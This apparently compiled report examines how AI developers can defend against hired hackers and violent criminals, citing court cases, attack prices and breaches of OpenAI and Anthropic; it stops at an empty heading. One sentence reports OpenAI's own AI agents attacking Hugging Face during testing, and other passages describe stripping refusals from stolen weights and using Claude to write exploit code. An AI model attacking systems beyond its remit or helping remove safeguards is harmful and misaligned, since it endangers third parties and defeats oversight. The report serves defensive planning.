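# Protecting AI developers from hired criminals and other well-funded attackers

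## What AI developers have to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Training such a model takes years of research and very large sums of money, and the result is a set of computer files that a thief could copy. Rival companies, governments and private individuals may therefore want to steal from a developer or put pressure on its staff. Some private investigators, criminal hackers and violent offenders sell their services, so a client with money needs no skill of his own. Defending a developer against such attackers requires computer security as well as guarding buildings, vetting staff and keeping threatened people safe.

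### The four targets

An attacker may want model weights, algorithmic insights, credentials and computing power, or influence over people.

An AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Security engineers use the word exfiltration for copying data out of the systems meant to hold it. The research institute RAND (2024) focused its study of theft from AI developers on the exfiltration of weights, because so much of a developer's spending on computing, data and research goes into producing them.

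The cost of training frontier models has grown quickly. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which draws on cost modelling by the research group Epoch AI, says the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Final runs are also the smaller part of developers' computing costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

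A thief pays for none of this. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only two more things, the computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the plan of how the model's parts fit together. In 2024 RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text. A competent thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Training cost is still an imperfect guide to what a stolen copy would sell for, because newer models soon overtake the copy and a company selling a service built on it would have to explain where the model came from. Training cost is a better measure of what a buyer saves by not training a model.

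A copy is also worth so much because the developer can't control how people use it or call it back. Developers limit misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, and by monitoring customers and closing the accounts of those who abuse the service. A thief who runs the model on his own machines escapes the monitoring. The trained refusals are part of the stolen weights, but he can remove them with further training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards and then redistribute the model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a criminal holding such a model would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push a company towards caution.

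Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, including ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, and run it more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A developer that learns a rival's methods can therefore do more with the chips it already has. It can also skip much of the searching that Epoch AI estimates took up about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing.

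Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model he builds afterwards, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors published it would have gained no working model, but he could have made all his later language models far more usable. A thief who can't exploit an insight himself may still sell it to someone who can, which matters a good deal when attackers work for hire. Insights are also hard to protect because they are held in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

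Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens that let a person or program into a system. They are seldom an attacker's final aim. An attacker with an engineer's credentials looks like the engineer to the developer's computers, and can work his way from there towards the weights or the research code. Computing power is worth stealing for its own sake. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market prospectus that it will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once the supplier has delivered all the capacity it has promised. An intruder who can start jobs on such machines could run a stolen model or train his own, though a large theft of computing time would be hard to hide from whoever checks the usage.

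The last target is influence over people. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, whether by choice, for pay or under threat. RAND's list of ways to obtain model weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the developer, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's warnings to investors that outsiders might seek jobs there under false identities and that employees might be pressured to share sensitive data. Companies about to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so these warnings show only what Anthropic thinks is possible. Some attackers want to make a researcher resign or an executive delay a product, rather than steal anything, and they may see threats against that person or their family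 as the quickest way to do it.

### Sponsor, intermediary and hired attacker

Paid attacks commonly involve three roles. The sponsor is the company, state or person who wants the attack done and pays for it. The hired attacker carries it out. An intermediary, such as a private investigator or a gang's broker, often finds the attacker, passes on the instructions and payment, and keeps the sponsor and attacker apart. A sponsor can also deal with the attacker directly.

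In a hypothetical case, the owner of a struggling AI company wants to know how a competitor trains its models at half his cost. He agrees to pay a private investigator a monthly fee for "market research". The investigator lists the competitor's engineers and sends two of the names to a hack-for-hire group abroad, which breaks into accounts or systems for paying clients. One of the hackers writes to an engineer, posing as a conference organiser, and captures her password with a false login page. Some weeks later the owner receives a memo about the competitor's training methods. The hacker has never heard the owner's name, and the owner deliberately avoids asking where the memo came from. The competitor's security team notices at most one odd login. If the engineer had ignored the message, the investigator might have offered a "consulting fee" to one of her colleagues who was in debt, and could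 have obtained much the same information.

The owner in this story could not have broken into an email account himself. Because attackers can hire skills they lack, a defender who judges enemies by their own technical skill will underrate the rich and unskilled ones. It is more useful to ask what an enemy could afford and whether anyone would take the job. Hiring an attacker may also cost less than the difficulty of the work suggests. RAND warns against estimating the cost of an attack as if the attacker had to build every tool from nothing, since state agencies develop their tools once and use them many times. RAND's point is about states, but it should also apply to a hacking group that spreads its costs over many clients.

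A sponsor who hires a hacker also buys distance from the crime. If the police catch the hacker, he may know only a broker's alias, and the sponsor can deny involvement with some plausibility. A developer that has identified the intruder may still not know who sponsored him, or whether the same sponsor is about to try again with someone else. Hiring also creates risks for the sponsor, because each added person is a possible witness and payments leave records. The hacker can also keep a copy of whatever he steals and sell it again, which harms the victim even more than the sponsor.

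Hiring of this kind is proven in some fields, where court records and official reports describe both paid hacking and paid violence. For AI developers, it is largely inferred from the value of the targets, the existence of a market in such services, and methods that have worked against other organisations, rather than from a public record of sponsors paying for attacks on AI laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, by hired attackers or by anyone else. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But it is not evidence of hidden hiring either. Developers have good reason to plan for hired attackers, though little basis for estimating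 precisely how often such attacks occur.

### Five motives

Rival companies want to catch up, so they care most about insights, and about weights if they can use them without being discovered. Courts can seize their assets and imprison their executives, so legal deterrence works better on them than on most attackers. The same risk gives them a strong reason to act through intermediaries.

States may want all four targets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a country short of advanced chips can partly make up for the shortage with better algorithms, so research knowledge has strategic as well as commercial value. States also have the most patience and the largest staffs. They can use their own officers, and may hire criminals when they need more people or want to be able to deny involvement.

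Profit-seeking gangs will steal whatever they can turn into money, such as credentials they can resell, data they can hold to ransom, or insights they can sell. A gang working for itself tends to move on when a target becomes too expensive to attack, but a hired gang may persist because its client chose the target and may raise the fee.

Some ideological attackers believe that AI development endangers or impoverishes people and want to stop it, while others might want to publish a model's weights because they object to a company controlling them. Aggrieved individuals have a personal quarrel, for example over a dismissal or over harm they believe a product did to them. They may have little money, but a former employee knows the buildings, colleagues and routines, and a current one may hold a working pass. RAND puts hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists in the same class because it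 ranks attackers by the resources behind an operation, not by motive.

A sponsor may act from ideology or revenge while the attacker he hires wants only the fee. The sponsor's motive then determines what the attacker goes after and how long the funding lasts, while the attacker's own motive determines how much personal risk he will take.

### Where one defence serves against several attackers

Attackers with very different aims use many of the same methods. A fake login page works the same way whether a rival, a gang or an intelligence service paid for it, and a login system that requires more than a password helps defend against it in each case. RAND listed 38 methods of attack on model weights and judged that eight were probably feasible for only the two strongest of its five classes of attacker. Blocking the more widely available methods hinders nearly every attacker, and a developer can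 do this without first deciding which attackers it faces. Limiting the number of people who can reach the weights also helps against many kinds of attacker, because fewer people then hold access that a gang could steal, a broker could buy or an angry employee could abuse.

The overlap has limits, most clearly in distillation, where a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model without breaking in. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese firms together created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies warned in September 2026 of such campaigns by six China-based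 firms. A developer that sells answers to the public cannot stop distillation by guarding its servers, so it has to detect the false customers.

A defence can also protect one target and do nothing for another. Model weights are so large that a cap on the data leaving a network could slow their theft considerably, but a cap can't stop an engineer from carrying an insight out in her head. It also can't protect her at home, where an attacker who wants to frighten her needs only her address. Protecting her there requires people who assess threats and guard houses.

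States can use methods that would defeat a defence adequate against criminals. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that the leading developers stood at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of protection. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter. RAND's third level is aimed at organised criminals and insiders, and the two higher levels at the more capable state operations. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to its request for comment.

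## How hackers and violent criminals are hired

Court cases in Britain and the United States show who paid for some past attacks, how much they paid and how the police found out. None of the victims was an AI developer, but they include companies with valuable secrets and people whose work had made them powerful enemies, and a developer or its staff could be in the same position. Some of the accounts rest on guilty pleas or jury verdicts, and others only on charges that no court has tested.

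### Hacking for companies, private clients and states

In 2015 Daniel Kaye, a self-taught British hacker, took a job attacking Lonestar, the largest internet provider in Liberia. Britain's National Crime Agency said that a senior employee of Cellcom, a competing phone company, had hired him (National Daily, *British Hacker Who Took Down Liberia’s Internet Sentenced To 3-Years Imprisonment*). Kaye flooded Lonestar's network with traffic, and by 2016 the attacks had grown so large that they knocked out internet access in much of the country. Prosecutors said in court that the aim was to let Cellcom poach dissatisfied customers (Bloomberg, *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian Phone Company*, 2019). Lonestar had earned more than $80 million a year before the attacks, and Citi Newsroom quotes a statement that its revenue then fell by tens of millions. A London judge sentenced Kaye to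 32 months in prison in January 2019.

Reports disagree about what Kaye earned. According to court documents cited by The Bush Chicken, a Liberian news site, the Cellcom employee offered him up to $10,000 a month. AFP's *Briton jailed for large-scale Liberian cyber attack* gives a total of about $30,000, citing the court hearing, while Bitdefender's *British Hacker-for-Hire Goes to Prison for Liberian Telecom, Deutsche Telekom Mirai Attack* mentions an alleged $100,000. The attacks lasted more than a year, so a monthly fee of up to $10,000 could have added up to either total. Even the highest figure is a small fraction of what Lonestar lost.

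Clients hired Aviram Azari, a former policeman who ran a private intelligence firm in Israel, to manage "projects" that he described as intelligence gathering. He paid hacking groups to break into the targets' accounts with deceptive emails, and the groups sent him lists of their progress against each victim. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*, clients paid him more than $4.8 million between November 2014 and September 2019, and he had thousands of victims. They included climate campaigners and critics of Wirecard, a German payments company. Azari pleaded guilty, and in November 2023 a New York judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit the $4.8 million.

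Azari's clients are still largely unknown. Some of the documents stolen from climate campaigners reached the press, and federal prosecutors said the oil company ExxonMobil used the resulting articles to fight state investigations, according to WNYC's *Private detective who led a hacking attack against climate activists* (2023). But the Department of Justice did not accuse ExxonMobil of ordering the hacking, and its announcement named none of Azari's clients. One victim told Azari that if he was truly sorry he should name the people who had hired him, but he told the court only that "there will come a day", Common Dreams reported.

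At least one of the groups Azari paid was in India. CyberMaterial (2023), drawing on Reuters reporting, identifies it as BellTroX. US prosecutors had indicted BellTroX's founder over a 2015 hacking scheme in California. According to the same account, an older Indian company, Appin, pioneered the trade, and India's hack-for-hire industry operates with relative impunity. Azari's campaign ran until 2019, so the indictment evidently did not stop the supply of hackers. Azari was easier to catch because he travelled, and US authorities arrested him on a trip to the United States in September 2019.

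States also buy hacking services from contractors. i-Soon is a nominally private Chinese company whose main customers, according to US prosecutors, were China's police and intelligence ministries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) summarises an indictment covering roughly 2016 to 2023. i-Soon allegedly charged the ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 of their bureaus, and took in tens of millions of dollars. Its targets included American news organisations, a large religious organisation and the foreign ministries of several Asian governments. Prosecutors charged eight employees and two police officers. All ten were at large when the court unsealed the indictment in March 2025, so these remain allegations.

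Sometimes an official ordered contractors to break into a particular target. In many other cases, prosecutors say, Chinese contractors broke into whatever they could reach and looked for a buyer afterwards. If the ministries did not want the data, the contractors sold it to someone else. Prosecutors charged two other hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, with breaking into American technology companies, law firms and universities in this way, and said that Zhou sold some of the data through i-Soon. Contractors like these could steal an AI developer's data before any sponsor had shown an interest in it.

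Peter Williams had access to the code he stole through his job as general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to get into a device, and its exploits were meant only for the US government and selected allies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker. The broker openly advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. He and the broker signed contracts for a payment at each sale and further payments for technical support. In February 2026 a Washington judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

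The US attorney put the sale price at up to $4 million, but the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, which is also what Lawfare reports he made. Some of the support payments may never have come due, which could explain the gap. His employer lost $35 million, about 27 times what he seems to have received. Nothing in the case suggests that the broker dealt in AI models or research, but it does show that a senior employee, who had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, could find a foreign buyer for his employer's secrets and keep selling to it for three years. At Tesla and Coinbase, by contrast, outsiders went looking for employees to bribe.

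### Violence for pay

Masih Alinejad is an Iranian-born journalist in New York who campaigns against Iran's treatment of women. American prosecutors describe a series of plots against her by the Iranian state, beginning with plans to kidnap her in 2020 and 2021. When those failed, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military and intelligence organisation that answers to Iran's Supreme Leader, offered $500,000 for her murder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Russian Mob Leaders Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison For Murder-For-Hire* describes how the job passed down a chain of criminals. The Guards approached Rafat Amirov, a senior figure in an Azerbaijani faction of the Russian mob, and gave him Alinejad's home address. Amirov brought in another member, Polad Omarov, who chose Khalid Mehdiyev, a member living near New York City. Mehdiyev received $30,000 from the Guards' advance and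 spent part of it on a rifle.

He watched her home repeatedly in late July 2022. On 28 July, as he drove away, police stopped him for a traffic violation and found the loaded rifle in the car. Omarov then threatened to kill Mehdiyev's mother and brother, partly because the Guards wanted their money back. A jury convicted Amirov and Omarov in March 2025, and in October a judge sentenced each to 25 years, less than half the 55 years prosecutors had asked for. Iran has dismissed the allegations against its intelligence officers as baseless, according to Al-Monitor (2025).

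By 2024 the Guards had tried again through someone else. Farhad Shakeri, whom prosecutors call an asset of the Guards, had served time in a New York prison with Carlisle Rivera, a convicted murderer. From Iran, Shakeri offered Rivera $100,000 to find and kill Alinejad, and Rivera brought in a friend, Jonathan Loadholt. The two men spent months searching for her before the FBI arrested them in November 2024. Shakeri remains at large, but Rivera and Loadholt pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced Rivera to 15 years in January 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brooklyn Man Sentenced To 15 Years In Prison For Murder-For-Hire Plot*. Loadholt was sentenced to 10 years in May, according to the department's *Staten Island Man Sentenced For His Role In Plot*.

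European gangs hire much younger people. In March 2025 Johannes Natland, an 18-year-old from Stavanger, Norway, flew to England to kill someone for €25,000. Another teenager had recruited him, and an English-speaking handler calling himself "Agent 47" directed him remotely. Armed police found him with two guns in a Huddersfield hotel room and arrested him before he learned who his target was. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot* says he was working for the Foxtrot Network, a Swedish crime group with links to the Iranian government. A jury convicted him in July 2026 after a retrial, and Cyprus Mail's *Norwegian teen sentenced to 20 years for UK murder plot* (2026) reported that a judge sentenced him to 20 years' detention on 16 October. The police have not identified the target. According to LiFO's *Έφηβοι εκτελεστές προς ενοικίαση*, a Greek summary of a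 BBC investigation, they are still examining whether the intended victim was an underworld figure or someone the Iranian state wanted dead.

*Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes how young people carry out threats, assaults or killings for a fee, often on remote instructions, which lowers the risk to the criminal network behind them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this "violence as a service" and set up a taskforce called Grimm to fight it in April 2025. In its first year the taskforce made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people with links to such violence (Euronews, 2026). By June 2026 Europol was warning that criminals recruit children on an "industrial scale" (ABC News, 2026).

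Foxtrot mostly fights over the drug trade, but the BBC investigation also links the network to attacks for the Iranian government. A state that hires such a gang doesn't have to recruit anyone itself, because the gang already has people who find teenagers, supply weapons and give instructions. A private sponsor who could reach the gang's leaders could in principle use the same organisation, though none of these prosecutions involves a private sponsor.

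Russia has hired petty criminals for arson. In October 2025 a London judge sentenced Dylan Earl, a small-time drug dealer, to 17 years for organising a fire at an east London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Prosecutors said he had acted for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Jake Reeves, who helped him find the men who set the fire, received 12 years. The work did not require a trained intelligence officer, and a building without a military guard is an easy target for such criminals.

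The reported plot against Armin Papperger is closer to what an AI executive might fear, because he runs a company, the German arms maker Rheinmetall, which supplies Ukraine. CNN reported in July 2024 that, according to American and other Western officials, US intelligence had discovered a Russian plan to kill him and had warned Germany, whose security services then protected him. A senior NATO official spoke publicly about the plot in January 2025, and the Kremlin denied it. The evidence is weaker than in the Alinejad cases because it comes from officials' statements rather than a trial. CNN's report also did not establish that Russia had hired a criminal to kill him.

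### What the work costs

The sums below come from the prosecutions already described. They include offers, payments and totals, so they give only a rough idea of a market price.

| Work | Sum | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting a phone company's network, 2015–16 (Kaye) | Up to $10,000 a month; reported totals of about $30,000 and $100,000 | Guilty plea, but press reports conflict on the pay |
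| Hacking campaigns against thousands of people, 2014–19 (Azari) | More than $4.8 million from all clients together | Guilty plea and forfeiture order |
| Breaking into one email inbox, about 2016–23 (i-Soon) | About $10,000 to $75,000 | Indictment that no court has tested |
| Eight stolen exploit components, sold over three years (Williams) | Up to $4 million; he had to forfeit $1.3 million | Guilty plea and forfeiture order |
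| Murder in New York, 2022 (Amirov and Omarov) | $500,000 offered; $30,000 reached the gunman | Jury verdict |
| Murder in New York, 2024 (Rivera and Loadholt) | $100,000 offered | Guilty pleas |
| Murder in England, 2025 (Natland) | €25,000 offered | Jury verdict |

All of these sums are small for a company or a rich individual. Over nearly five years, Azari's clients together spent about one-sixteenth of what RAND estimates it cost to train GPT-4. Breaking into an email account is far easier than stealing a frontier model's weights, so the table doesn't show what stealing weights would cost. But an engineer's inbox may hold research plans, and i-Soon's prices suggest that a sponsor could easily afford to have many inboxes hacked.

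The price of a murder varies about twentyfold, depending on who is paid. Amirov's $500,000 was for a senior criminal with an organisation behind him, whereas Natland's €25,000 was for a teenager with no record of such work. Mehdiyev, who was to fire the shots, had received only 6 per cent of what the Guards offered Amirov. A sponsor's budget is therefore a poor guide to the skill of the person who carries out the attack, though it may better indicate how many attempts the sponsor can make.

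The fee also doesn't indicate how much harm to expect. Kaye and Williams each caused losses in the tens of millions of dollars and were paid a small fraction of that. In either case, a developer that estimated a likely attacker's budget from the value of what he might steal or destroy would have guessed far too high, and might have concluded that nobody would attempt the attack.

### Where the deals break down

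Neither side of a criminal contract can go to court if the other cheats, and disputes about money are common in these cases. Loadholt complained in July 2024 that an expected advance of $10,000 had not arrived. According to LiFO's summary, Foxtrot's teenage killers often never receive their fee. The Guards wanted their money back once Mehdiyev was in custody. Reputation can partly replace a court, which may be why clients use established intermediaries like Azari, who had a business to protect. A new sponsor with no criminal contacts has few ways to tell who is reliable.

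He also can't easily tell who is a police officer. US prosecutors alleged in 2023 that Nikhil Gupta, working for an Indian government employee, had tried to arrange the murder of a Sikh separatist in New York for $100,000. The criminal contact Gupta asked for help was an informant for American drug investigators, and the supposed killer the informant introduced was an undercover officer. Kidnappers who seize cryptocurrency holders for their own profit don't need to find a client, so they are less likely to deal with an informant or an undercover officer.

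Once the police have a suspect, records of the deal help to convict him. People who work at a distance have to send instructions and report progress, which leaves a trail of messages. Mehdiyev sent Omarov pictures and videos from his stakeouts. Natland's phone held the terms of his job and a selfie with a gun that he had sent to his girlfriend. Kaye was carrying $10,000 in cash when police arrested him on holiday in Britain, and Citi Newsroom reports that the National Crime Agency tied the money to the Lonestar attack. Williams had signed contracts with his buyer.

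Many recruits are also bad at the work. Before he left, Natland told a friend that he would get a lot of money and that somebody was going to die. British border officials stopped him at Manchester Airport and released him to catch the next flight home, but he took a taxi to Huddersfield, according to The Times of Israel's *Norwegian teen sentenced to 20 years for plotting UK murder*. Rivera spent months watching a house Alinejad had already left, as Newsday (2026) reported from the court papers. Her moves had made the sponsor's information out of date, and Rivera complained to Shakeri that she was hard to catch.

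Careless attackers are easier for police to catch afterwards, but they are still dangerous, sometimes to people nobody meant to harm. In February 2025, an 18-year-old recruited by the same teenager who hired Natland shot dead a young man near Stockholm who was on his way home from work at McDonald's. According to LiFO, the victim was not the intended target. The Swedish journalist Diamant Salihu told the BBC that Foxtrot looks for ever younger killers because they take more risks and think less about the consequences.

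The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied the hacking in the Azari case and notified some of the victims. According to its director, complaints from some of them led prosecutors in New York to open an investigation, and the lab gave the prosecutors data at the victims' request (Deibert, *Jail Time for Private Detective*). Azari's victims were spread across many organisations and countries, so a single suspicious email would have revealed very little. A developer that deletes such emails without reporting them may be throwing away part of the evidence against an intermediary who works for many clients.

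### How often the sponsor pays

No court has convicted the sponsor in any of these cases. The longest sentences went to intermediaries and hired attackers, including 25 years each for Amirov and Omarov and 20 for Natland. Kaye was the only defendant when a London court jailed him. The Guards who ordered Alinejad's murder and the two Chinese police officers in the i-Soon indictment remain at large. The Department of Justice's announcement does not name Azari's clients. LBC's *Norwegian teen hitman who came to UK to carry out murder* reported at Natland's sentencing that the police still did not know who or where his handler, "Agent 47", was.

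Europol's Grimm taskforce arrested 193 people in its first six months. Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) lists 84 recruiters, 63 people who carried out or planned attacks, 40 who helped them and 6 instigators. The instigators make up about 3 per cent, and some of them may be gang leaders acting for themselves rather than for an outside client. Police later arrested five suspected organisers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France in August and September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). One of them is suspected of a leading role in Foxtrot.

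Governments use other penalties against sponsors and buyers whom they can't arrest. Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian broker's network the day Williams was sentenced. The State Department has offered up to $10 million for information about the i-Soon defendants. Sanctions make it harder to use American banks and suppliers, and an indictment makes foreign travel risky. These penalties should hurt a company with Western customers much more than a Russian broker that, according to Lawfare, says it sells only to buyers outside NATO.

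A sponsor who escapes punishment can hire new attackers, as the plots against Alinejad show. The Guards lost some money and a team of criminals when Mehdiyev was arrested in 2022, but within two years they had hired another team for a fifth of the price. Alinejad and her husband told the court in January 2026 that they had kept changing homes and limited their contact with their children. A developer therefore has reason to keep protecting the target after a hired attacker is arrested.

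Intermediaries might be the best way to find a sponsor, since they have usually dealt with him or someone close to him. But even after four years in custody, Azari declined to name his clients in open court. CBS News reported that Shakeri talked to American authorities, but he remains at large.

### Whether companies hire criminals

There is strong evidence that states hire hackers and violent criminals. A jury accepted that the Iranian government paid for the 2022 plot against Alinejad, and two guilty pleas support the account of the 2024 plot. The i-Soon indictment alleges that Chinese ministries bought stolen data on a large scale, though no trial has tested this allegation.

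Kaye's case is the best proof that criminals are hired to attack a company's competitors, but accounts differ on who hired him. At sentencing, the judge told Kaye that "a rival company" had paid him, according to HuffPost UK, and prosecutors said that Cellcom had hired him. The National Crime Agency attributed the hiring to a senior employee, and National Daily reported that there was no suggestion Cellcom knew. Nobody has suggested that Orange, the French telecoms group that later bought Cellcom, was involved. The case proves that someone at a company paid a criminal to damage a competitor for the company's benefit, but not that a board approved the plan. The distinction hardly matters to the victim, since one manager with access to $10,000 a month was able to have its network taken down.

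Azari's business suggests that companies may have hired hackers. Private clients paid for the hacking, and the targets included critics of a payments company and campaigners against oil companies, both of whom threatened commercial interests. But a wealthy individual, a law firm or an investor might have had the same interests, and without the clients' names nobody can say how many were companies. The other businesses in these cases sold hacking or traded in its products. BellTroX and i-Soon broke into accounts, and the Russian broker bought stolen exploits to resell.

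No case here shows a company paying for violence. A business that wants to hurt a competitor has cheaper and less dangerous means, as Kaye's employer found, and executives charged with murder would face far longer sentences than the 32 months Kaye received. Corporate violence therefore seems unlikely, but a single owner or manager who had stopped weighing these risks might still pay for it.

### What the known cases leave out

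Almost all of these cases became public because something went wrong for the attackers. The murder plots against Alinejad and in Huddersfield failed, so a defender who read only about them could underestimate hired killers. *Adolescentes recrutados para matar* (Sandford, 2026) reports that police blame Foxtrot alone for about 35 killings in Europe.

The hackers mostly succeeded before they were caught. Azari's campaign lasted nearly five years, i-Soon's alleged intrusions about seven and Williams's thefts three. Others may never have been caught. A murder leaves a body, so the police know it happened even if they never learn who paid, but the owner of a copied inbox may not notice because the emails are still there. The number of prosecutions is therefore a particularly poor guide to how often clients hire hackers. It also doesn't show how many sponsors made inquiries and gave up, which one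 would need to know to judge whether long prison sentences deter anyone.

These prices may also be too low. Rivera's $100,000 and Natland's €25,000 were offers to people who were later caught, and more careful criminals may have turned down the same jobs or charged more. i-Soon had dozens of government offices as customers and little fear of arrest at home. A private client who wanted to get into one engineer's mailbox secretly might have to pay a good deal more than i-Soon's customers did.

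## Attacks on AI developers so far

Outsiders have broken into leading AI developers several times and copied at least one model's answers on a large scale. None of the incidents below is a proven case of a client paying a criminal to attack a developer.

| Date | Target | What outsiders reached | How it came to light | Is anyone shown to have paid for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Company-wide Slack channels, including details of GPT-4 | Press reports in 2024 | No |
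| Late 2025 | OpenAI, through its supplier Mixpanel | Customers' names, email addresses and account data | OpenAI told its customers | No |
| Announced February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges | Anthropic announced it | Anthropic accuses three companies of the copying, but no hired criminals are known |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, through a supplier | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model | Press reports | No |
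| July 2026 | OpenAI | Staff ChatGPT accounts and an internal code store | The intruders, from the security firm Hacktron AI, told OpenAI | No sponsor is known; OpenAI later paid Hacktron a $6,500 reward |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Sales, personnel and IT systems, and Slack messages according to the intruders | The intruders, from the start-up Cathedral Systems, told Anthropic, which says it had already noticed some of their activity | No |

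The table covers digital attacks by outsiders. It does not include the theft of AI secrets for which a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026; the recording device that OpenAI found in a conference room in October; or the attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's staff messaging system, Slack, and took details of GPT-4. OpenAI says he reached only channels open to the whole company, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Those channels may still have held valuable research. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

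OpenAI did not announce the intrusion, and the public learned of it from press reports in July 2024. Those reports said the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after the hack.

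Even if OpenAI was right that the hacker was a private individual, he could have been working for a private client. His name and motive are still not public. Of the known break-ins, this one looks most like the work of a hired attacker, because he took research information and, as far as anyone has said, never told the company about it. But someone acting out of curiosity could have done the same.

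### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI

Hacktron AI is a small security firm that uses AI to find flaws in software. On 23 July 2026 its researchers found a bug in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit the bug. They were using a version that Anthropic offers to approved security specialists, but the attempt failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day it had written working code.

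The forum's server held login tokens, which keep users signed in without retyping a password. To the researchers' surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through an employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers could read files in an internal code store called Monorepo and suggest changes to them. They suggested one harmless edit, to add their firm's name to a documentation file, and then stopped. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this took them less than 72 hours from their first look at the forum. It also reports that, according to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after hearing from them.

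Accounts differ on how much Monorepo would have been worth to a thief. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that it is a large store of the company's algorithmic secrets, though they don't think it contains model weights. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. Its review found only "limited reads" of code changes and of descriptive data about private code. The researchers say they did not study or download any source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. The damage was therefore small, but mostly because the researchers, unlike a thief, chose to stop.

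The break-in was also cheap. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI use, under a third of the lowest price that i-Soon allegedly charged for one email inbox. The figure excludes the time and skill of three specialists, so a client would have had to pay more. Criminals can get similar tools. The security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that online forums sell illicit access, for as little as $800, to the kind of account Hacktron used. If AI can do more of the expert work, a sponsor will have more people he could hire.

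OpenAI paid Hacktron its $6,500 reward on 1 September, and said the money was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for the actions against Discourse. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence after the Hacktron break-in and an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents during testing. The engineers found and fixed "a number of serious issues", he said.

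### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

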